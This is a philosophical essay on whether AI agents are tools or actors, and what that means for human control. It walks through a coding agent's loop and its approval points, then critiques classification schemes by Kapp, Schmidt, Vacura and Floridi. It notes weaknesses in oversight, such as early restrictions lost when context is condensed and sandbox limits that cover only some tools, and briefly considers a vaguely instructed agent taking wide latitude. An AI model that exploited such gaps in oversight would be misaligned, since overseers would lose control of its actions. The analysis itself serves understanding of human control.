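# Is AI a new kind of technology that acts by itself, and what would that mean for human control?

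## What does it mean to say that a technology acts by itself?

Some writers think artificial intelligence (AI) is an agent rather than a tool, because it can act without a person directing it. Others think it is a tool like any other, or at most another automatic machine, and that only the people who build and use it act.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that "AI is not just another tool; it is an agent", as quoted in The News International's *When AI decides* (2026). The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the American common-law rules on acting for someone else, takes the opposite view. It classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though only "at present". The legal scholar Noam Kolt cites that passage in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), but he distinguishes between kinds of AI. He considers ChatGPT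 and image generators tools because a person chooses the model, gives it a narrow job and stays largely in control. He calls the newer systems known as AI agents "not mere tools, but actors". People who disagree about whether AI is a tool may therefore be thinking of different systems.

The choice between tool and agent also leaves out many machines. A tool, in the strict sense, works only while a person directs it, as a hammer does. An automaton, such as a clockwork music box, has its own power and control, so it runs without an operator. Few people would call a music box an agent. Showing that an AI system is more than a tool is therefore not enough to show that it acts.

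### From a program to an AI agent

In a rule-based program, a programmer writes down every rule. A payroll program may have a rule that taxes income above a certain threshold at a higher rate, and anyone who can read the code can trace a result back to the line that produced it. Much twentieth-century AI was rule-based. Researchers tried to model human intelligence as computation over meaningful symbols, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls "classical AI". Typical industrial robots still follow complete scripts, with little sensing and no learning.

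To make a neural network, its builders set up a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, often billions. They feed in examples, and a training procedure compares each output with the desired one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, although no one wrote a rule for doing so. Whatever rule it has is spread across all those numbers, and its builders usually can't work out what it is. This causes opacity, the lack of a usable explanation of why a system produced a given output.

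A language model is a neural network trained on text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The model uses these numbers to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training on very large amounts of writing makes the output fluent, and further training on examples of good answers makes the model useful as a chatbot. By itself, the model only takes in text and produces text, so a person has to carry out any advice it gives.

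An AI agent consists of a language model, a set of instructions, access to other software, and a loop that feeds the result of each step back to the model as new input. A program that engineers call the harness supplies everything except the model. Anthropic, for example, describes its coding agent as a model, Claude, inside a harness, Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand, such as drafting an outline, checking it, and then writing the document. In an agent, the model's own output determines the next step, which suits problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Access to other software alone doesn't make a system an agent in this sense.

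*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. It presents Anthropic's definition alongside that of its competitor OpenAI, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The paper itself treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: autonomy, interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. A definition broad enough for most of the present debate is that an AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using software, devices or other systems.

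### One request, step by step

Suppose a user starts a coding agent in the folder that holds a faulty program and types "find and fix the fault in this program". The sequence below combines two manufacturers' accounts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), follows the data through each round of the company's coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* supplies most of the details in the right-hand column.

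| Stage | What the system does | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The harness loads its settings. | The user decides which actions need approval, and can ask for a plan before any edit. |
| Prompt | The harness joins the request to standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder. | The user words the request and can add lasting rules. |
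| First output | The model outputs a tool call, a piece of text in a set format that names a command. Here it is the command that runs the program's tests. | If the settings require approval, the harness waits for a yes or no. |
| Execution | The harness runs the tests and adds the error messages to the prompt. | The user can press a key to cancel the command. |
| Search | Further tool calls find and open the files that the error messages point to. | The user can type a correction, which reaches the model when the running calls finish. |
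| Edit | The harness saves a copy of the file and then changes it. | The user can refuse the edit, or restore the copy later. |
| Check | The harness runs the tests again. If they fail, the search resumes. | A limit on the number of rounds, if someone set one, ends the run. |
| End | The model outputs a message with no tool call in it, and control returns to the user. | The user inspects the change, keeps it, undoes it or asks for more. |

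The model in this sequence only outputs text. The harness, an ordinary program, carries out what the text specifies, including any work on files, but it cannot work out where the fault lies. If anything here acts, it is the system as a whole, and "the model did it" is shorthand. Anthropic's guide says that Claude "decides" what each step requires. Though natural, that wording assumes an answer to one of the questions in dispute.

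Almost every entry in the right-hand column is optional. After the request, the whole sequence can finish with no further human action. Recent versions of Claude Code usually start in a mode that doesn't ask the user about each action. A classifier program reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. A user who wants to approve each edit has to switch to another mode.

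Some of the stops are also weaker than they look. The saved copies cover only files, and Anthropic warns that nothing comparable exists for actions on remote systems such as databases. Bolin points out that in Codex, the protective barrier around commands applies to the harness's own command tool, and tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Detailed early instructions may also be lost, because a model can take in only so much text at once. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the harness condenses the earlier conversation when space runs out. If the user's first message included "don't touch the billing files", that restriction could drop out halfway through the job, which is why Anthropic tells users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

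### Automatic and autonomous

A machine is automatic when its makers have fixed in advance how it responds. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room is colder than the temperature set on its dial and off when the room is warmer.

Operational autonomy is the ability to run for some time without direct human intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this technical kind of autonomy as a matter of degree, and as relative to human control. A driverless car has a good deal of it. The passenger names an address, and for the next half hour the car's software sets the speed, changes lanes and brakes for cyclists, in combinations of traffic that no engineer listed beforehand. By the clock alone the thermostat would win, since it can run all winter. What the car has and the thermostat lacks is a wide range of responses between one human decision and the next,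 so a figure for how long a machine runs unattended means little without a description of the task. (The scales that engineers use to grade autonomy try to capture this.)

Autonomy in the strong sense means setting one's own goals or norms. The passenger can do this, for example by calling off the trip because the visit now seems unkind, or by giving up cars on principle. The car may take another route, but it doesn't choose another destination or judge whether the trip is worth making. Philosophers connect this stronger autonomy with responsibility and personhood, and the Encyclopedia notes that a machine can have a degree of the technical kind without raising any question of responsibility. When Anthropic writes that Claude "works autonomously but stays responsive to your input", it can only mean autonomy in the operational sense.

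The coding agent belongs in the same category as the car. It arrives at intermediate aims, such as finding the right file, but the user supplies the overall aim. This classification gets harder to defend as instructions become vaguer. Kolt discusses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to make a million dollars on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, whether there are unstated limits, and when the agent should check with the user. The user has set the goal only in outline, and the system's output determines most of what it amounts to in practice. The system still isn't setting its own goals, because the user chose to aim for a million dollars. But the difference between choosing means and choosing ends is one of degree, and the wording of a request can move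 a system somewhat closer to choosing ends.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. Someone who takes part in each decision is in the loop, someone who watches and can step in is on the loop, and someone who does neither is out of the loop. These terms describe the arrangement rather than the machine, since the same coding agent fits all three. Its user may approve every command, watch and be ready to stop it, or leave it to run unattended. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks, which amounts to a move from in the loop to on the loop.

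These labels can make human control sound stronger than it is. Being on the loop helps only if the person can tell when to step in, and Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some users of agents misjudged this. Being in the loop may be only a formality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humans are officially always in the loop when armed forces use AI, but software that identifies targets reduces what those humans contribute, especially when speed is crucial.

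People can still be involved when they are "out of the loop". Human intervention covers any act by which a person sets, approves, corrects, stops or repairs what a machine does. For example, the user who has gone to lunch set the task and may have to repair the result.

### Three questions in one dispute

Harari's sentence "AI is an agent, not a tool" gives one answer to two separate questions, and listeners may readily add an answer to a third. The first question is whether AI belongs in a category that no earlier technology occupied. That depends on how one sorts technologies and on what the earlier ones could do. The second is whether the machine acts in any sense that goes beyond a thermostat throwing its switch. That depends on what one requires of an agent. The thermostat qualifies if an agent is merely a thing that does something, but philosophers have proposed much stricter criteria.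 The third question, whether people are still needed, is more practical and depends on what can go wrong, how quickly, and whether anyone can undo it.

A coding agent told to remove duplicate records from a shop's live customer database might do the job perfectly while everyone is asleep. A script on a nightly timer could have done the same job unattended decades ago, and no one thought such scripts were agents or a new category of technology. One could still put the coding agent in a new category because a language model generates its steps, while a script follows fixed code. But that is a claim about how the agent works inside, and a sceptic can accept it and still deny that the system acts in any demanding sense.

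Suppose that the agent really does act, in that it chose its steps based on what it found, and that it deleted four hundred customer records that weren't duplicates. A driverless car also chooses its steps, so the agent isn't the first machine to do so. Nor is its ability to act a reason to do without people. The harness can't restore records on a remote system, so the shop now depends on whoever made a backup, and it would have been better off if someone had limited the agent's access before that night.

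## How have technologies been sorted by what they leave for people to do?

A person using a hammer supplies both the strength and the aim, while a person using a thermostat does little more than set the temperature. Philosophers and engineers have sorted technologies by such differences since the nineteenth century. Claiming that AI is a new kind of technology requires some account of the old kinds, which usually comes from these classifications.

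### Kapp: tools in the likeness of organs

Ernst Kapp, a German geographer and philosopher, argued in 1877 that people make tools in the likeness of their own organs, mostly without realising it. He called such tools organ projections. The English extracts from his book, *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (Kapp, 2018), include an illustration captioned "The American axe and the human arm". In a passage quoted on organism.earth's *Ernst Kapp* page, he applies the term to the craftsman's tool and to scientific apparatus for measuring tiny particles. He also explained international telegraph cables as a projection of the nervous system.

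Kapp held that artefacts resemble human organs in form. The blogger Ralf Keuper quotes a comparison with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who claimed only that artefacts amplify what organs do. Kapp's stricter claim is hard to reconcile with the wheel. In *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen pointed out that several of the oldest and most important inventions had no model in nature, and gave the wheel turning on its axle as his main example.

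Even where a tool does resemble an organ, you can't tell from the likeness how much work the person still does. Kapp's term "organ projection" covers both an axe, which a person has to swing, and a telegraph cable, which nobody does. A neural network, named after nerve cells, would also count as an organ projection.

### Schmidt: first the strength, then the control

In 1954 Hermann Schmidt, a German physicist and control engineer, proposed a scheme, quoted by Gehlen, that sorts technologies by what they leave for the person to do. With a tool, the person supplies both the physical strength and the mental effort. With a machine, a technical source supplies the strength. With an automaton, the person's mental effort is no longer needed either, and the device alone achieves the purpose that people have set. Schmidt thought that technology was complete at this point, so he left no further stage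 for later inventions.

Sun and Gualeni (2025), in *Between Puppet and Actor*, give glasses and notebooks as examples of tools, and a water mill as an example of a machine, because it runs partly by itself but still needs an operator. The automata Schmidt had in mind were the early products of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that he helped to found.

"Mental effort" is a vague criterion, since an abacus also spares its user some thinking, and Sun and Gualeni list it among the tools. Gehlen's discussion makes the criterion more precise. Someone hanging a picture looks at it, nudges one corner, looks again, and stops when it is straight. Schmidt called this circuit of acting, noticing the result and correcting a "circle of action", and he thought that every meaningful human act had this form. An automaton contains a circuit of the same form. Gehlen's example is the thermometer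 in a hot-water tank, which switches the heating current on or off according to the temperature that the heating has produced. An ordinary car doesn't qualify, because it changes what it does only on commands from outside. (Gehlen added, in 1957, that a car that steered itself was technically conceivable.)

Kapp's theory treats the axe as the projection of a human organ, but Schmidt did not think the thermometer was one. Liggieri (2023), in *Between Technology and “Humans”*, quotes an undated manuscript in which Schmidt insists that "no organs are projected". The device instead takes on the relation between an action and its result, which doesn't have the shape of any organ. The body regulates blood pressure in a circuit much like the tank's, but Gehlen thought the two shared only a form, and that nobody had come any closer to building life.

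Schmidt's third stage removes only the human operator. Someone still has to choose the purpose, and Sun and Gualeni add that people must design, maintain and upgrade automata. Sun and Gualeni also think software agents closely resemble Schmidt's automata, because these programs make some decisions without human intervention.

Other engineers divided mechanisation and automation much more finely than Schmidt, who used three stages. Ulrich (1968), a German review, lists fourteen scales, including two with five stages and one with twelve for machine tools alone. Because the scales differ so much, a device having its own stage in one of them is weak evidence that the device is new in kind. To judge that, one has to look at the criterion that defines the stage.

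### Ihde: where the device stands in experience

The American philosopher Don Ihde was interested in something else, namely how a person experiences a technology while using it. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, summarises the four relations in Ihde's 1990 book *Technology and the Lifeworld*:

- In an embodiment relation, the person perceives the world through the device and hardly notices it, as with a telescope.
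- In a hermeneutic relation, the person reads the device to learn about something else, as with a thermometer.
- In an alterity relation, the device itself holds the person's attention, much as another human would. Pavanini's example is a doll.
- In a background relation, the device changes the surroundings without anyone noticing it, as a ventilation system does.

One device can move between these relations in an afternoon, so they aren't stages. A person who chats with a language model has an alterity relation to it. If the same person only asks it to summarize a long report, the relation is closer to hermeneutic. A coding agent that works unattended in another window is in a background relation to the person.

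Ihde's scheme can include AI without a new category, but only because it leaves out control. A doll and a chat model can both be the other party in an alterity relation, although the doll does nothing.

Pavanini has a deeper objection to some work in postphenomenology, the school that Ihde founded. He thinks it sometimes treats technology as affecting something exclusively human that was already there, whereas he believes technology helped shape the human species from early on. If he is right, it is too simple to say that a person's strength and control pass to a device, because people never had those abilities in a finished form without tools. Schmidt might have accepted much of this, since Liggieri reports that he considered human life without technology impossible. But the objection makes little difference to how we sort a crane, because we only need to compare what workers on a building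 site did before it arrived with what they do now.

### Vacura: six stages

In *More than a tool* (2025), the philosopher Miroslav Vacura builds on Ihde's interest in experience by arranging technologies in a historical sequence. He sorts them by how far, and in what way, they come between people and the world. He describes five existing stages and a hypothetical sixth.

The earliest technologies extend a limb. Vacura illustrates this with the blind man's cane, an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The man feels the pavement at the tip of the cane rather than the handle in his palm. Similarly, a hammer's user notices it as an object only when something goes wrong, such as when it breaks.

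Simple mechanisms such as levers and pulleys make up the second stage. They change the direction or size of a force, and Vacura thinks they require more understanding than a stick does. He cites an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Siegler asked children to predict which way a loaded balance would tip. The children mastered harder arrangements of weights as they grew from about four to ten years old. A rod can belong to either stage, depending on whether someone pokes with it or uses it as a lever.

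In the third stage, the device has its own source of motion, as steam engines and traditional cars do, but a person still controls every movement. Vacura regards even a crane as an extension of the operator's limbs, because an experienced operator concentrates on the load rather than the control levers.

The fourth stage adds built-in logic. His standard example is an industrial robot that repeats a programmed sequence unattended. Large neural networks are the fifth stage.

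A machine with conscious experience would belong to the sixth stage, if anyone ever built one. Vacura calls this stage a borderline case and notes that some philosophers don't accept that a non-biological system could be conscious. He includes it mainly to distinguish consciousness from unpredictability, since people may be tempted to infer that an unpredictable machine is conscious.

#### Why he splits AI in two

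Rule-based AI belongs with the factory robots in Vacura's scheme, because people can identify the cause of every step it takes, and a human author's intention lies behind each one. If a rule-based program refuses someone a loan, a programmer can find the rule responsible and ask its author why it is there. A neural network trained on past loans might refuse the same applicant without containing any rule that somebody wrote.

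Vacura thinks the common label "artificial intelligence" hides this difference. The difference has little to do with when the two approaches were invented. He points out that both go back to the middle of the twentieth century, though neural networks needed better mathematics and cheaper computing to become practical.

He gives neural networks their own stage mainly because they are opaque, and he distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Technical opacity comes from size, since nobody can check trillions of connections one by one. Epistemic opacity means that nobody can fully reconstruct, in meaningful terms, how an input led to an output. A complete printout of the loan network's arithmetic wouldn't remove this opacity, because a list of multiplications isn't a reason for refusing a loan. Phenomenological opacity means that the network's own hidden logic comes between what people intended and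 what they get, whereas the cane carries the man's intention straight to the pavement.

Vacura connects this with trust. When a factory robot malfunctions, engineers can stop it, find and repair the fault, and then trust it again. He thinks people can make only probabilistic predictions about a neural network, so they should trust it much less.

#### Two kinds of autonomy

Vacura also separates operational autonomy from socio-epistemic autonomy, which would be independence from human practices, norms and ways of interpreting things. A factory robot has some operational autonomy but no socio-epistemic autonomy. He cites the philosopher Sabina Leonelli, who showed how much computing systems depend on people to label, sort and interpret data, and adds that this dependence can increase even as a machine needs less supervision. The loan network might process applications all year with nobody watching,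 but people had to decide what counts as a bad debt before anyone could train it.

Socio-epistemic autonomy differs from autonomy in the strong sense. People set their own goals while relying on a language and customs they didn't invent, so a system's dependence on human practices doesn't by itself show that it has no goals of its own.

Vacura's use of "autonomy" isn't entirely consistent, either. He grants rule-based machines operational autonomy but also writes that they "have no autonomy", and he calls neural networks partially autonomous. He seems to mean that a network follows rules formed during its training instead of rules written by a programmer. That difference is real, but it falls well short of choosing one's own norms, because the builders' data and training procedure produced those rules.

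#### The comparison with dogs

Vacura explains how neural networks are still tools by comparing them to dogs, a comparison borrowed from the philosopher John Sullins. If technology means manipulating nature to achieve human goals, then the dogs that people have bred and trained for thousands of years are a technology. A guide dog serves a purpose people chose for it, but no trainer can predict or control everything it does. Vacura concludes that neural networks are tools in the same way, and therefore not just tools.

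The comparison illustrates well how people can train something without writing its rules, but it is awkward for anyone arguing that AI is new. If dogs count as technology, then people had a trained, partly unpredictable and rather opaque technology long before they had cranes. Vacura could reply that his stages cover only things that people build, but he would then have to give up Sullins's broad definition, and the dog would be an analogy rather than an example. Vacura also mentions that dogs have some consciousness, while present AI, according to the scientific consensus he cites, has none. So a dog, if it belonged in his sequence at all, would probably be in the sixth stage, ahead of every AI system.

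### Six artefacts in two schemes

The table applies each author's criterion to six things. Schmidt wrote long before the last two existed, so applying his criterion to them extends his idea.

| Artefact | Schmidt | Vacura | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Tool | Stage 1: extension of a limb | No. The person supplies strength and control. |
| Crane | Machine | Stage 3: own source of motion | No. The engine lifts and the operator steers. |
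| Thermostat | Automaton | Stage 4: built-in logic | Slightly. A simple one is just a metal strip that bends with heat, which is a clear case of feedback but hardly a case of logic. |
| Fixed-program factory robot | Automaton if one asks whether it needs an operator, doubtful if one asks about feedback | Stage 4: built-in logic | Yes, if the robot doesn't sense the results of its work. |
| Chat model | Automaton at most within one reply | Stage 5: neural network | Yes. Vacura puts it above the thermostat, although it stops and waits after every reply. |
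| Coding agent | Automaton | Stage 5, with a rule-based harness from stage 4 | Yes. Schmidt's criterion puts it in the same class as the thermostat. |

The factory robot is a hard case for Schmidt because it can meet the feedback criterion less clearly than a thermostat does. A robot might weld the same six points whether or not there is a car in front of it. Such a robot needs no operator, but it doesn't use the result of its welding to correct anything. Its motors may correct the position of the arm, but that is a more limited kind of feedback.

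Vacura's scheme puts the chat model and the coding agent in the same stage, so it misses a difference that Schmidt's criterion captures. Someone who asks a chat model for a letter reads the result, finds it too long, and asks for a shorter one. The person compares and corrects, so the circle of action still runs through the person. In a coding agent, the harness returns the test results to the model, which tries again without anyone reading them. Both may use exactly the same network.

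Schmidt's criterion has the opposite weakness. He would call both a thermostat and a coding agent automata, although anyone can explain why the thermostat turned the heating on and perhaps nobody can explain why the agent opened one file before another. His scheme is more useful for judging whether a device needs an operator, and Vacura's is more useful for judging how hard it will be to find the cause of a mistake.

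### Does the break between rules and neural networks hold?

Vacura places machines with built-in control in the mid-twentieth century, but steam engines had governors from the late eighteenth. Two weights spun with the engine. When it sped up, they swung outwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed down, they dropped and the valve opened again. Vacura lists steam engines in the stage where human will controls every movement, but the governor made these adjustments without anyone controlling it. This counts mainly against his boundary between powered machines and machines with logic, but it also shows that self-regulation can't be what makes neural networks new.

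Vacura has two replies to cases like this. First, he describes the stages as ideal types, meaning simplified models that bring out a contrast, and he expects some technologies to fall between them. A steam engine with a governor can then be a borderline case. Second, he says the stages are cumulative, so a later technology often keeps features of earlier ones. A coding agent, for example, can combine a neural network with an ordinary program. Both replies seem fair as defenses of the scheme as a description. But Vacura also claims that a "significant break" separates neural networks from earlier AI, and calling the stages ideal types is no evidence for a break.

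The evidence he does offer is partly about predictability, where he overstates the contrast. He calls rule-based systems "fully predictable and interpretable". But in a payroll program with thousands of rules written by dozens of programmers, one rule might tax people where they live and another where they work. An employee who moves house in the middle of the month would then pay twice, which nobody intended or foresaw. A chess program that searches millions of positions by written rules can likewise find a move that its programmers would never have thought of.

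Vacura partly concedes that rule-based machines can be unpredictable when he explains how engineers diagnose one after it has done something unexpected. In his conclusion, he calls neural networks "fully unpredictable", although he has just said that people can predict them in terms of probabilities. If a network labels 99 out of 100 cat photographs correctly, its users can predict its output fairly well.

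The remaining difference is that people can explain a rule-based program's behaviour afterwards, but even this depends partly on size. A full explanation of one move by a rule-based chess program may involve millions of positions, while a neural network with five adjustable numbers is easy to work through by hand. Vacura sensibly limits his fifth stage to large networks, but this means that technical opacity doesn't neatly separate neural networks from rule-based programs.

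Epistemic opacity has a different problem, because it may describe our knowledge more than the machine. If researchers worked out how the loan network arrives at its refusals, the network would lose the feature that put it in the fifth stage, even though none of its numbers had changed. That would be odd if the stages are kinds of machine.

It is less odd if they are kinds of relation between people and machines, and Vacura could say that they are. He says that an object is a tool partly because of people's attitude to it, and what people are able to know about a machine could count in the same way. I find this the most natural reading of his scheme, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that the problem of trust is "not only psychological, but also ontological", meaning that it is also about what the machine is.

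Interpretability research may also reduce the opacity itself. Researchers look for patterns inside a network that correspond to something people can name, then alter a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. Vacura acknowledges this work and calls explainability one of the main areas of research on neural networks, but he doesn't consider how its success would affect his fifth stage. The networks would remain as large, but their epistemic opacity would gradually decrease, which looks more like a difference of degree than a break.

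Phenomenological opacity might remain even after a complete explanation. A user could know exactly how a chat model works and still not feel the world through it the way the blind man feels the pavement through his cane. But nobody feels the world through a factory robot either, so this opacity doesn't distinguish the fifth stage from the fourth. Vacura also acknowledges that some neural networks can work like the cane, for example in assistance systems that anticipate what users intend and correct their movements to match.

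The most durable part of Vacura's case is that programmers wrote the factory robot's rules, whereas nobody wrote the loan network's. This stays true whatever researchers later discover about the network. It also matters in practice, because a programmer can correct a faulty line of code, while a network's builders usually have to train it further and then check what else has changed. Vacura blurs the difference a little by saying that rule-based systems can also "learn". The difference is still a better reason than opacity to give neural networks a separate stage, but it establishes less than his conclusion that they are a "qualitatively new form of technology".

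### Where his picture of language models is out of date

Vacura describes language models as predicting the next expression from a context of up to several thousand words, though models on sale in 2025 could take in hundreds of thousands. He says they typically have several billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but elsewhere writes of trillions of connections. He classes them as weak AI, which he defines as systems for a single narrow task such as predicting the weather. That definition is a poor fit for a model that can draft a contract and, inside a harness, repair a program.

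His larger omission is tool calls, since he discusses language models only as producers of text. Including them would strengthen his case for operational autonomy, because a coding agent can go through hundreds of steps, whereas a chat model waits for its user after each reply. It would also complicate his case about opacity, because people can read a coding agent's commands, file changes and test results. Someone who can't explain why the network produced a command can still see what the command does and refuse it. Chat models and coding agents both belong to his fifth stage, so people can't use the stage to decide which one is safe to leave unsupervised.

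## How have technologies been sorted by what they act on?

Kapp, Schmidt, Ihde and Vacura all start from a person and ask what a device extends, takes over or hides. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) starts from the device's position. In *Technology’s In-Betweeness*, he argues that every technology comes between a user and something the user wants to deal with. Economists have also sorted technologies by whether they help people improve or invent other technologies. Both approaches suit AI agents better than a comparison with arms and nerves does, because coding agents work mostly on other technology.

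### Floridi's three orders

A hat comes between a person and the sunshine, and sandals come between a person and hot sand. In both cases Floridi calls the person the user. He found no ordinary word for the other side, the thing that invites the use or makes it possible, so he called it the affordance. The sunshine, for example, is the affordance for the hat. (Psychologists use "affordance" for a possibility of action, such as the chance to sit that a chair offers. To avoid confusion, Floridi switched to "prompter" in his 2014 book *The Fourth Revolution*, but he left the scheme almost unchanged.)

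A first-order technology stands between a human and nature. Floridi thinks the axe is probably the oldest example. First-order technologies needn't be simple, and he includes the assault rifle, which stands between two humans. Many other animals also make first-order technologies, such as sharpened sticks.

A second-order technology stands between a human and another technology (human–technology–technology), as a screwdriver does between a person and a screw. Keys act on locks in the same way, and cars on paved roads. A screwdriver is a tool, so not all tools are first-order technologies. Floridi thinks no other animal makes second-order technologies to any significant extent. These technologies tend to come in matched sets, like nuts and bolts, which require specialised makers and trade. He considers the engine the most important second-order technology because it supplies energy to other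 technologies. Watermills had harnessed rivers for centuries, but the Industrial Revolution spread only once people had engines they could put wherever they needed them.

In a third-order technology, technology occupies all three places. A modem connects one computer to another over a telephone line. Before any data passes, the modems at the two ends automatically exchange signals to set how they will communicate, a process called handshaking. Floridi's other examples include barcodes, which are meant for scanners to read, driverless cars, heating systems that adjust themselves to a household's habits, and high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within milliseconds. He put high-frequency trading at three quarters of American share trading in 2013. He writes that people are then at most on the loop and often out of it altogether, benefiting from technology they may not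 know exists.

Floridi thinks the computer is to the third order what the engine is to the second. With computing, he claims, people have for the first time technologies that "regularly and normally act as autonomous users of other technologies". (He goes on to suggest that human users could become redundant, which is a separate and much larger claim.)

### What the user can see

The 2014 book also describes how a technology connects to its user and to whatever it works on. The first connection is the user interface, and the second is the protocol. Someone splitting wood with an axe controls both, since they hold the grip and can sharpen the blade. A driver uses the gear stick and the pedals but rarely thinks about how the engine drives the wheels. With a modem, both connections are hidden from the user. If it breaks, a specialist has to deal with everything, and Floridi expects specialists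 to become more powerful as people rely more on higher-order technologies.

This pattern fits modems better than AI agents. A coding agent works on other programs mostly through typed commands and text files, which people can read, whereas nobody can understand what two modems are exchanging by listening to them. In this respect a coding agent is closer to the axe than to the modem, although Floridi's scheme groups it with the modem whenever it uses one program to act on another.

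### Why Floridi thinks there is no fourth order

Floridi accepts that engineers can put any number of technologies in a row, but maintains that there is no fourth-order technology. He argues that a longer chain always reduces to a series of triples, each of the first, second or third order. He doesn't explain how to divide the chain, but the simplest way is to take each technology in turn with its two neighbours.

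Suppose a person asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The agent edits the source code and runs a compiler, which is a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. The compiled program then runs on the shop's server. This gives a chain of four: person, agent, compiler, server. It contains two triples:

- The agent stands between the person and the compiler. This is human–technology–technology, so it is second-order.
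- The compiler stands between the agent and the server. This is technology–technology–technology, so it is third-order.

If the server then sends payment details to a bank's computer, the chain gains the triple compiler–server–bank, which is also third-order. A chain that starts with a person and continues through *n* technologies contains *n* − 1 triples, of which one is second-order and the other *n* − 2 are third-order. A chain with a hundred technologies would therefore have 98 third-order triples and no new kind of triple.

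In an endnote, Floridi compares this to the way philosophers distinguish a language from a metalanguage, which is a language for talking about another language. He thinks pairs of a language and a metalanguage are enough, however many languages are involved. Explaining in English how to translate a French sentence into Italian, for example, seems to need a third level, a meta-metalanguage, but he thinks such pairs can account for it.

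The argument works as a point about the length of chains, but dividing a chain into triples leaves out how closely a person is involved. The triple agent–compiler–server is the same whether the person approved the command a second ago or left the agent running for the weekend. So Floridi's remark that people are at most on the loop with third-order technologies doesn't follow from the triple. A person who approves every command is in the loop of a chain that contains a third-order link. Judging how close the nearest person is requires looking at the whole chain and the settings.

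### Do the three orders cover every case?

Floridi calls his distinction "both sound and complete". The argument about chains can't establish completeness by itself, because it assumes that every triple belongs to one of the three orders. One way to check completeness is to list the possibilities. The user may be a human or a technology, and the affordance may be nature, another technology or a human.

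| User | Working on nature | Working on technology | Working on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Axe: first-order | Screwdriver: second-order | Assault rifle: first-order, according to Floridi |
| Technology | Automatic irrigation valve: no order | Modem: third-order | Recommender system: no order |

In an automatic irrigation system, a controller reads a sensor in the ground and opens a valve when the soil is dry. The controller is the user, the valve is in the middle, and the soil is the affordance. This pattern, technology–technology–nature, isn't one of Floridi's three. Similarly, when a recommender system selects the next video for someone to watch, the ranking program is the user, the screen is in the middle, and the viewer is the affordance.

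Floridi could reply that people count as part of nature, which would explain why he calls the rifle first-order. That would reduce the six combinations to four, but one of the four, which includes both the valve and the recommender system, still fits none of his orders.

He could also say that the viewer is the user, because the viewer opened the app to find something to watch, and that would make the app second-order. One could equally say that the company uses the app on the viewer, which would make the app first-order, like the rifle. All of these descriptions may be true of the same evening, but none covers the program's selection of a video that neither the viewer nor anyone at the company chose.

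The best defence in the valve case is that a ploughed field with pipes in it is no longer nature. This is reasonable, but it would also remove many examples from the first order, since the wood an axe splits often comes from a planted forest. It also doesn't help with one of Floridi's own examples, a projected 3D printer that would assemble itself and build a colony on the Moon, because the printer would use lunar materials that people haven't altered.

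#### Where does a person's use end?

Even the screwdriver is hard to classify. Floridi describes the screw as standing between the screwdriver and two pieces of wood, which, taken literally, is technology–technology–nature again. But he treats screws as first-order, so he presumably thinks the person uses the screw by means of the screwdriver.

But if a person who uses one technology to operate another is using both, the person who typed the request is also using the compiler and the server. The coding agent's chain would then contain no third-order link. Floridi needs to explain why someone using a screwdriver also uses the technology it acts on, while someone using a coding agent does not.

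The 2014 book says that third-order technology "requires autonomous processing capacities", which seems a good test of what counts as a user. A screwdriver has no such capacities, so it is never a user. The classification is still incomplete, because an irrigation controller does process information by itself, but its valve fits none of the three orders.

#### Defining the third order by its user

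The easiest repair is to call a technology third-order whenever its user is another technology, no matter what it works on. In *Technologies, Inbetweenness and Affordances*, the architecture researcher Alexander Koutamanis (2023) summarises Floridi in almost this way, writing that third-order technologies "remove or replace humanity from the loop". By this definition, the valve, the modem and the recommender system are all third-order.

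Widening the third order in this way would define it by a different rule from the first two, which differ in what the technology works on. It would also lose something that interested Floridi, who thought that once technologies deal only with each other, mediation becomes internal to them. A recommender system doesn't fit that description because it affects people directly. Knowing that a technology belongs to the wider class also wouldn't help much in predicting what can go wrong, since its members fail in very different ways: a faulty modem drops a connection, a faulty valve can ruin a crop, and a faulty recommender system may show a child something horrible.

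It is probably better to replace the single numbering with two separate questions: who or what uses the technology, and what the technology works on. The first question is more useful for thinking about human control, provided one also asks how far back in the chain the nearest person is.

Two of Floridi's remarks don't fit even this larger grid. He complains that technologies often make people "work like interfaces", as when a driver turns the steering wheel to follow a navigation system's directions. This puts the person between two technologies. He also observes that slaves, whom Aristotle called living tools, could play the part of third-order technology and put their masters out of the loop. If so, a master could be out of the loop long before computers existed, because someone else did the work.

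### Classes of uses, not of devices

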